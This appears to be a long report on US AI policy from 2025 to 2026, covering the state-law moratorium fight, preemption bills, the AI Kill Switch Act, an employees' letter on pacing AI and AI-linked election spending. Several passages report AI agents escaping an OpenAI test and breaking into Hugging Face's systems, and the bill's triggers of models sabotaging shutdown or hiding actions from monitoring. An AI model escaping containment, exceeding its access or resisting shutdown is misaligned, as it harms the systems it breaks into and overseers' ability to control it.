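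Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate instead of the usual 60 votes, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are not mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz therefore tied the moratorium to BEAD, a $42.5 billion federal programme that brings broadband to places without it. He added $500 million to the programme, and any state that took some of the new money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. A state that broke this condition could also lose its share of the original $42.5 billion.

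According to Obsolete, Montana's share of the programme equals 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York. Cruz's version would therefore have put heavy pressure on rural states, many of them Republican, and very little on New York.

Few of the laws at risk were about catastrophe. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, listed examples in her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. They included Colorado's law against discriminatory algorithms, Montana's law on faked election videos and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers and others from imitations of their voices.

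### The coalition and the failed compromise

Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed the moratorium, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) also lists labour unions, faith groups and more than 100 organisations representing consumers and children among the opponents. The conservative Heritage Foundation objected that the moratorium would weaken states' power to protect children and working families.

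Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, became the central figure. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) says she was motivated mainly by her support for Tennessee's AI laws and her long campaign for a federal law on children's online safety. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years. It exempted state laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

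That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) published an analysis arguing that the wording might not protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Other groups sent it to the Senate's leaders the next day. Meanwhile Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, attacked the deal on Bannon's show. Davis told Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that 3,000 people had contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. He also urged the White House to stay silent, which it did.

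Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday evening. She said the deal could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives" (quoted in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment removing the moratorium. Even Cruz voted for it, and only Thom Tillis voted against.

The real margin was much smaller. By Nguyen's count, Blackburn and two other Republicans had brought the opponents to 50 votes on Monday evening, but a tie would not have passed the amendment. Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, then became the 51st. In *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts a moratorium supporter's account that the near-unanimous vote was a way to save face once the measure was lost.

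### What the safety groups added

Four AI safety organisations were prominent in the fight, and their ties to longtermism differ:

- **The Future of Life Institute** has the ties described earlier, including its co-founder Jaan Tallinn.
- **Encode** employed Nathan Calvin, who had come from the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.
- **LawAI** began as the Legal Priorities Project, which based its research agenda on longtermism.
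- **Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI)** has a weaker link. Its co-founder Eric Gastfriend, who runs a telehealth company, told Matsakis in 2023 that he was paying for it himself.

Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* says that without Encode, ARI, LawAI and others, Blackburn might not have changed her mind. Transformer's publisher depends on Coefficient Giving, so it may be inclined to think well of these groups. Jason Van Beek, the Future of Life Institute's chief lobbyist, instead endorsed Bannon and Davis's account of the victory. His view is more persuasive because he had every reason to claim the credit for his own side. But Blackburn's office denies that Bannon talked her out of the deal.

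The governors and attorneys general would have objected anyway, since the moratorium threatened laws they had signed or enforced. MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption* reports that ARI, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen gathered 25,000 petitions in two weeks. But senators can easily ignore petitions.

LawAI's analysis probably mattered more. It gave Blackburn a specific reason to doubt the deal when one or two votes could decide the outcome. Lawyers for musicians or children's groups might have found the same flaw, though perhaps not overnight. The safety groups therefore most plausibly contributed speed, legal skill and coordination to a campaign that others had made possible.

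Opponents of the moratorium won without persuading senators to worry about extinction. Encode's statement in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* was about fake pornography and scams. Mowshowitz, who does worry about extinction, noticed that hardly anyone mentioned it. The publication *Transformer* guessed that a moratorium covering only laws like SB 1047 would have passed, a guess that the bills of 2026 would come close to testing.

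### The case for one national rule

The industry argues that AI models cross state borders, so a developer may have to satisfy every state at once. A large state can also set rules for the whole country, because companies rarely build a separate model for each state. Supporters of preemption say that Congress should set the rules, and that uneven rules would slow American companies competing with China. They add that small companies would suffer most, because they can't afford as many lawyers as Google.

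The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but most of that ($561 billion) would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

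Opponents reply that different laws do not necessarily conflict. When Obsolete's writer asked for examples of AI laws that placed incompatible requirements on a company, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI. Differing definitions are a nuisance, but a company can usually comply with the strictest version. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a better example in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He said some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages but restrict the data they would need to do it.

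The argument about small companies is strongest for laws like Colorado's, which covered many businesses that merely use AI. It is weak for the frontier AI laws in California and New York, which mostly do not apply to small companies.

Many opponents would accept a national rule if it were a good one. Dario Amodei sympathised with the wish for uniform rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", because it would stop states from acting when there was no federal plan. Congress's record gives opponents reason to doubt that it would pass one. California passed a privacy law in 2018 despite similar complaints about a patchwork of state laws, and as of 2025, according to Obsolete, Congress had still not passed a national one.

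### The defence bill and Trump's order

Republicans tried again in November 2025. Trump called for the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes, to include a ban on state AI rules, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said his party was considering it (Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban*, 2025). The opponents were again an unusual mix. UnHerd (2025) lists Bannon and the Republican governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders alongside Gavin Newsom. The attempt failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

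Trump then acted without Congress. His order of 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to some of their remaining broadband money, and agencies had to consider similar conditions for other grants. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to look for ways to preempt state laws under their existing powers.

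Trump's advisers also had to draft a bill for Congress that would leave alone state laws on child safety, data centres and the government's own use of AI. These exemptions answered some of the objections from the summer, but they applied only to the proposed bill, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law.

A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center pointed out in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025). The task force has to persuade judges, and its main argument, that states are interfering with interstate commerce, is hard to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork came from other states. Agencies also need authority from Congress to add conditions to grants, and the order limits the broadband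 penalty to what federal law allows.

By late November 2026 no court had ruled on the central question, but the administration had still pressured states. In February the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill much like California's SB 53. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, who wrote the bill, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

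Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, but legislators had already postponed the original law in 2025. Elsewhere the order had less effect. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law despite CCIA's request for a veto, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June that states were regulating AI more.

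### The bargain offered in 2026

Some of the moratorium's opponents had never objected to preemption itself. In March 2026, Blackburn proposed a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, creators and conservatives. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) traces this formula to Mike Davis, who had helped defeat the moratorium.

The more important proposal came in June from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. In July Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

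| Proposal | What states would lose | Duration | Federal safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | Enforcement of nearly all AI laws | 10 years | None |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 2025 | Similar, for states taking new broadband money, with some exemptions | 5 years | None |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on building models | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits |
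| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | 3 years | Safety plans, incident reports and outside audits |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not yet published | The same, plus rules on AI that helps build new AI |

The June draft offered AI safety advocates a real trade. The largest developers would face an independent audit every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Advocates had lost compulsory audits in California twice. In exchange, states would lose control over how companies build models, the main subject of frontier safety laws. The audits would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

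The main concession the safety groups could offer was to accept a single federal rule. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said there was room for a deal because safety advocates and large developers both supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But groups in the coalition mostly campaigned against giving up state powers. Encode publicised a petition, supported by ARI, in which more than 3,800 Massachusetts voters urged Trahan not to cosponsor a ban on state AI laws.

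Narrowing the ban did not win over the wider coalition either. Technology trade groups backed the June draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticised its preemption clause. Leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers warned that companies would use the freeze to challenge state laws in court. No narrow moratorium had reached a floor vote by the elections, so Transformer's guess about one remains untested.

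### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. On 19 November Trahan published an outline that changed the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause so that it would override only state laws that protect people less than the federal one does. States could keep stronger laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes.

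A floor would give safety advocates federal rules with little effect on state laws. It would give the industry much less of what it wants, since a company would still have to follow California's law wherever that was stricter. Someone, probably a court, would also have to decide which of two different laws is "more protective".

Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that Trump can veto the bill. Democrats have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Trump's supporters can no longer pass broad preemption without Democratic votes.

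While this lasts, state laws stand unless a court strikes them down. Democrats also gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30. ARI had already begun hiring for a new branch to work on AI laws in all 50 states, according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

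## The 2026 campaign to slow AI and the White House response

By the time Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, it had become part of a much larger argument about the dangers of AI. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that AI agents had escaped from one of OpenAI's internal tests and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Over the next eight weeks, members of Congress introduced two bills on dangerous AI, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, and the heads of rival companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast. President Trump called the alarm a hoax, and critics accused effective altruists of planning it.

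### Two bills on the same day

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability.

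The bill would cover systems that take more than $100 million of computing to develop, if the company running them earns at least $500 million a year from them. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that could trigger an order, including a model sabotaging an instruction to shut down, hiding its actions from monitoring, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage in a way its developer did not intend. Officials would have to match the order to the danger, perhaps by cutting a system's computing power before shutting it down. The company would carry out the order itself, and defying it could cost $20 million a day.

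Lieu cited the Hugging Face breach as proof that the danger was real, but his bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems a company offers to others. The breach began during a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Four AI safety groups backed the bill as soon as it came out, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. They were the AI Policy Network, ControlAI, the Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium. They had presumably seen a draft, so at least some of them were in touch with the sponsors. Adam Thierer, whose proposal for a "learning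 period" had inspired the moratorium, opposed the bill. He told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that officials were more likely to misuse the power than to stop a cyberattack with it, and that companies might do the minimum the law required instead of competing on safety.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on the same day as the Kill Switch Act, but their draft of 4 June, nearly seven weeks before the disclosure, already required large developers to report serious safety incidents. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported the requirement at the time.

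The July version would have the government license competing organisations to check whether developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risk. Officials could revoke the licence of any organisation whose checks proved unreliable. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that had promoted this model of verification, welcomed the bill but wanted officials to have more power to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe was imminent. Neither bill limited how fast companies could develop new models.

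### The employees' letter

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the resulting systems. It said no company or country could slow down alone without putting itself at too great a disadvantage. It therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

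The letter asked for a way to slow AI development but did not demand that anyone use it yet. The blogger thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this distinction allowed people to sign even if they thought it was too early to intervene. The number of signatories rose from 1,171 in one version of the page to 1,224 a day later, and later reached about 1,300.

The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Some had serious reservations. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes Google's Danny Sawyer, who thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter.

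OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably to the letter. The day it came out, Sam Altman said in a podcast interview that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI for a total of three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. In the thread, which ANI's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reproduces, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He was optimistic about agreements between American companies but thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. The thread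 drew more than 170 million views, and 27 members of Congress reposted it.

Coxon told Axios that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and left before any of his shares vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what it would do as the pressure grew.

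Four days later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that two things had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face breach had also convinced him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of control, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
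2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Amodei did not want to stop training models. He wrote that slowing AI had "made little sense" when people first proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

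Altman agreed within hours and promised to admit outside evaluators too. He said pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks (Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026)). Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed. However, Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* cautions that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued against a broad slowdown.

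### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Trump responded on 14 September in a series of posts, calling the push for caution a "hoax", a "scam" and a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the people predicting disaster from AI had said the same about climate change. Fox News hosts repeated the comparison that day, according to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. Trump also told Huang that "the robots will not be taking over".

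Other officials blamed effective altruism. A Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Under Secretary Emil Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, said that organisations linked to effective altruism formed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" whose rules would handicap the United States. These quotations are from *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026).

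The Pentagon had its own dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use Claude without restrictions. Forlini quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint that effective altruists used "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm" the military, which makes most sense as part of that dispute. The administration also feared losing ground to China and, according to Forlini, a fall in the stock market, which AI shares had pushed up. Officials with these worries would have opposed a slowdown no matter who proposed it.

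The administration did take the breaches seriously. The Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking by their models, but said it did not want to get in the way of American dominance in AI (thezvi).

### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with AI companies. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to adopt the term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

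Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The table compares the main requests of the summer with what had happened by early December.

| Request | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside each leading company (Amodei) | Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors |
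| Compulsory checks by licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | No vote in the House |
| Federal power to order a shutdown (AI Kill Switch Act) | No vote in the House; Lieu wants one before January |
| Limits on the rate of progress (Amodei) | Companies still discussing what to measure |
| An international effort to develop tools for pacing AI (the employees' letter) | Trump has rejected an international slowdown |

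The accord comes closest to Amodei's first step, which was a small concession for the leading companies because Anthropic and OpenAI had promised it more than two weeks earlier. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of the evaluator METR employee-like access, and in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. An auditor who only visits and checks paperwork would be a weaker safeguard than these arrangements, so the strength of the accord's safeguard depends heavily on the standards due in January.

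Nvidia and Meta also joined the accord, although their chief executives had argued against slowing down, which suggests that it does not require anyone to slow down. Advocates gained some outside scrutiny from a hostile administration, but no law and no control over the pace of development. The companies had asked for much the same scrutiny, so the accord is poor evidence of the advocates' influence.

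### The Stanford Review's accusation

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed case that effective altruists had coordinated the campaign. It describes a "premeditated effort" to use the breach, the letter and Coxon's resignation to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Its evidence is mostly jobs, donations, grants and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum.

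Links like these are easy to find whether or not there was a plan. Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding, so almost any group of AI safety nonprofits will share funders and former colleagues. Evidence of planning would be something like a message, shared budget or schedule from before the events.

The Review reports that Anthropic ranks first among contributors to Obernolte's 2025–26 campaign and second among Lieu's. Companies cannot legally donate directly to congressional candidates, so such rankings combine donations from employees and company-run committees. The Review gives no amounts and does not show that any of the donors were effective altruists.

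Obernolte also had his own reasons to act. He has a master's degree in AI and had spent years trying to create a national framework for regulating it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026). The Review calls his July bill an "amended" version, which is right in that he and Trahan had revised their June draft. But they cannot have written the June draft to exploit a breach that OpenAI disclosed in July. The Kill Switch Act, by contrast, was a direct response to the breach, and AI safety groups supported it from the start, which is ordinary lobbying in the broad sense.

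**The letter's organisers.** The Review traces Guidelight to effective altruism through its leaders, Page Hedley and Steven Adler. Hedley has had a forum account since 2015, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy from 2024 to 2025. The Longview job is a documented tie to longtermism. The Review adds that Longview had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund, but the fund collapsed more than a year before Hedley joined Longview.

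The case against Adler is much weaker. He had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, the Review calls a "fellow effective altruist". Crawford is better known for promoting "progress studies", and in 2021 he published an essay on how it differs from longtermist effective altruism. In April, Adler also gave money to a political committee funded largely by an Anthropic-backed group. The donation shows that he supported AI regulation before the breach, which nobody would have doubted. The Review leaves out that Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which better explains how they could reach employees of AI companies.

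Encode's tie is real because it has taken money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute. The Review is wrong that Jaan Tallinn founded and leads both. He only co-founded the institute, and Max Tegmark is its president.

Every open letter needs organisers, and these two groups' role was public. The Review also misdescribes the letter as a call to slow down. The letter does not mention the Hugging Face breach, and collecting more than a thousand signatures from competing companies within a week would have been very quick, so the organisers had probably started work before the disclosure. If so, they did plan the letter, but not to exploit the breach.

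On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, which both have strong ties to the movement, published a 91-page investigation of the breach. According to the Review, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, started an effective altruism society at Exeter in 2015, and Redwood's largest donors include Coefficient Giving. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the report, used to work at Coefficient Giving, and her co-author Hjalmar Wijk worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

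Longtermist money therefore helped pay for the expertise behind the most detailed outside account of the breach, and Amodei linked to that account in his essay. This is probably the most important influence the Review identifies. But the Review points to no error in the investigation, and OpenAI had disclosed the basic facts a month earlier. The Review also mentions a past romantic relationship of Redwood's founder, which has no bearing on whether the account was accurate.

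### What Coxon's supporters arranged

The evidence of planning is much stronger for Coxon's resignation. The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread, so he had arranged at least the interview in advance. His X account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three AI safety advocates reposted the thread within 15 minutes, so somebody had very likely told them to expect it. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) names the three as Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project.

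Coxon has partly confirmed this. He says in the Hindustan Times article *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that he decided on his own to leave, then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. He also told the Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

Pirate Wires then reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. The outlet had an email from 9 September, the day after the resignation, in which the firm tried to book an interview for him, and two people with knowledge of the arrangement confirmed it. According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), the firm had also booked interviews for Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to coincide with Coxon's announcement; if so, it knew the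 date in advance.

On the day of that email, the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, and Coxon answered "Not at all". That was misleading even by his own account, since he had taken advice and organised the group chat. The blogger Althouse (2026) noted in *I’m real and these are my real beliefs* that Coxon's later denial covered only organisations, and only the time before he posted.

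The firm is not an effective altruist organization. It represents Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, but it has also represented the Gates Foundation and Timnit Gebru, one of effective altruism's harshest critics, according to RedState and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

The AI researcher Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, goes further. He accepts that Coxon is sincere but portrays him as a committed believer who joined the industry and then chose his moment to denounce it. Some of Coxon's history fits this portrayal. Coxon read Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school and mixed with London's rationalists, part of an online community that overlaps with effective altruism. Townhall reports that he received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a long-term future programme at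 Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, which, if true, gives him a documented tie to longtermism.

Coxon's career fits much less well, because he spent three years making models more capable, which many AI safety advocates consider harmful. A friend remembers failing to persuade him to stop, and a former colleague at OpenAI described him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Money does not explain his decision either, since he gave up his Anthropic shares and also attacked OpenAI, in which he kept equity.

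A small group of advocates therefore seems to have coordinated the publicity for one resignation. There is no comparable evidence that they planned it with the investigators, the company heads or the lawmakers who wrote the bills. In July, six weeks before Coxon resigned, Amodei signed the employees' letter and Altman talked about pacing AI on the same day. Musk had been warning about AI for over a decade. Coxon had also just accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, and the company seems unlikely to have arranged that shortly before it sold shares to the public.

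The Review also says little about lobbying by the companies. Altman was holding closed-door meetings in Congress and at the White House within days of the breach, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Much of the advocates' organising was public. After Amodei's essay, Astral Codex Ten published a list of ways for readers to help, including writing to their representatives and pledging to join a march on Washington.

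### Public opinion before and after the attacks

Most Americans already worried about AI. In a Politico poll that September, 63% said it posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. The pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, found that 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, and 80% expected widespread job losses within ten years.

PJ Media, which defended Trump's "hoax" posts as leadership, attributes the Politico result to an "information operation" that it says transformed opinion in less than a year. Its evidence for the change is a December 2025 poll on a different question, about data centres. A better comparison, though still not an identical question, is a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, in which 61% of Americans said AI could threaten civilisation. That result suggests that the 2026 campaign did not create the fear.

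Shor found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in the week after Coxon's resignation as in the whole previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues, about level with crime. Even if a large majority believes that AI might end humanity, those people may still vote based on the cost of living.

Forlini asks whether officials who attacked effective altruism would weaken it or give it "the biggest platform it's ever had", and reports that hostility to AI seemed to grow after the attacks began. The attacks can explain only part of this growth, because they came within days of Coxon's thread and Amodei's essay. Even if more people heard of the movement, that doesn't mean more people agreed with it.

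The advocates' access to Congress did improve. Soares told New York magazine's Intelligencer that he had arranged to see one representative in Washington, and that about six came with urgent questions, such as how much time was left. When a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents, three of the five witnesses came from AI safety organisations. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, showed a slide about the Hugging Face breach. One sympathetic viewer said that every senator there wanted new legislation and much stricter liability for AI developers.

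## Election spending from 2022 to 2026

By the autumn of 2026, rival groups of AI donors had spent tens of millions of dollars to influence that year's congressional elections. A longtermist donor had tried something similar in 2022, with poor results.

### The Flynn race of 2022

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, provided nearly all the money for a super PAC called Protect Our Future. The PAC said it would back politicians who took pandemic prevention seriously. It spent about $24 million in that year's Democratic primaries, including around $11 million to support Carrick Flynn, who was running for a new congressional seat in Oregon.

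Flynn had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and at CSET, where he co-wrote the 2020 paper on chipmaking equipment. He ran on pandemic preparedness and economic growth, not AI. MIT Technology Review calls him effective altruism's first political candidate.

Flynn's supporters in the movement reasoned about the race much as Greaves and MacAskill reason about AI. In a forum post called *The best $5,800 I've ever donated to pandemic prevention*, one supporter preferred a 1-in-500 chance of getting $65 billion for biosecurity to a guaranteed $10 million. The $5,800 was the most that one person could legally give Flynn. By one estimate, individual effective altruists gave him about $900,000.

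Flynn had grown up in Oregon, but few local people knew him, and he had voted in only two of the previous 30 elections. One constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds", and another took him for a Russian bot. A local Democratic organiser wrote afterwards that three advertisements for him often ran in a single hour of television, yet voters still did not know what he stood for. Andrea Salinas, a more experienced politician, beat him by about 38% to 19%.

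Effective altruists disagreed about what to learn from the Oregon race. *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid*, posted as the results came in, suggested that the movement's lessons might be worth more than the race had cost. Two months later, another forum writer argued that effective altruists should stop seeking office and try to persuade sitting politicians instead. The candidates whom AI safety donors backed most heavily in 2026 were established state legislators who had passed laws, so some of these donors seem to have learned from the Oregon race.

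### Leading the Future and Public First

The AI industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. Its largest donors are the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. They want light regulation and federal law to preempt state AI laws.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that had spent heavily in 2024 to punish the industry's critics and reward its allies in both parties. Leading the Future passes most of its money to two other committees, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Meta planned to spend another $65 million on state elections through its own committees, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

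News reports often say that Leading the Future raised $125 million or more, but that figure seems to include pledges. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* reports that the group's own filing put its income at about $76 million by 14 October 2026. That is close to the combined total of the $25 million each from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans.

Public First, the rival network, wants stricter rules for AI developers. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. Its super PAC Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and its super PAC Defending Our Values supports Republicans. Much of their money comes from a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to name its donors. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

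*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its $40 million could not go towards elections. Public First Action gave its super PACs about $24 million, according to figures from election filings in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), but other donors had given more than enough to cover this. The restriction matters less than it sounds, because if Anthropic's money pays for staff and issue campaigns, more of the other donors' money is free for elections.

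### Which donors have ties to longtermism

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million of his own money to a Public First super PAC, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, July 2026). His past role as an adviser to Open Philanthropy is a documented tie to the movement.

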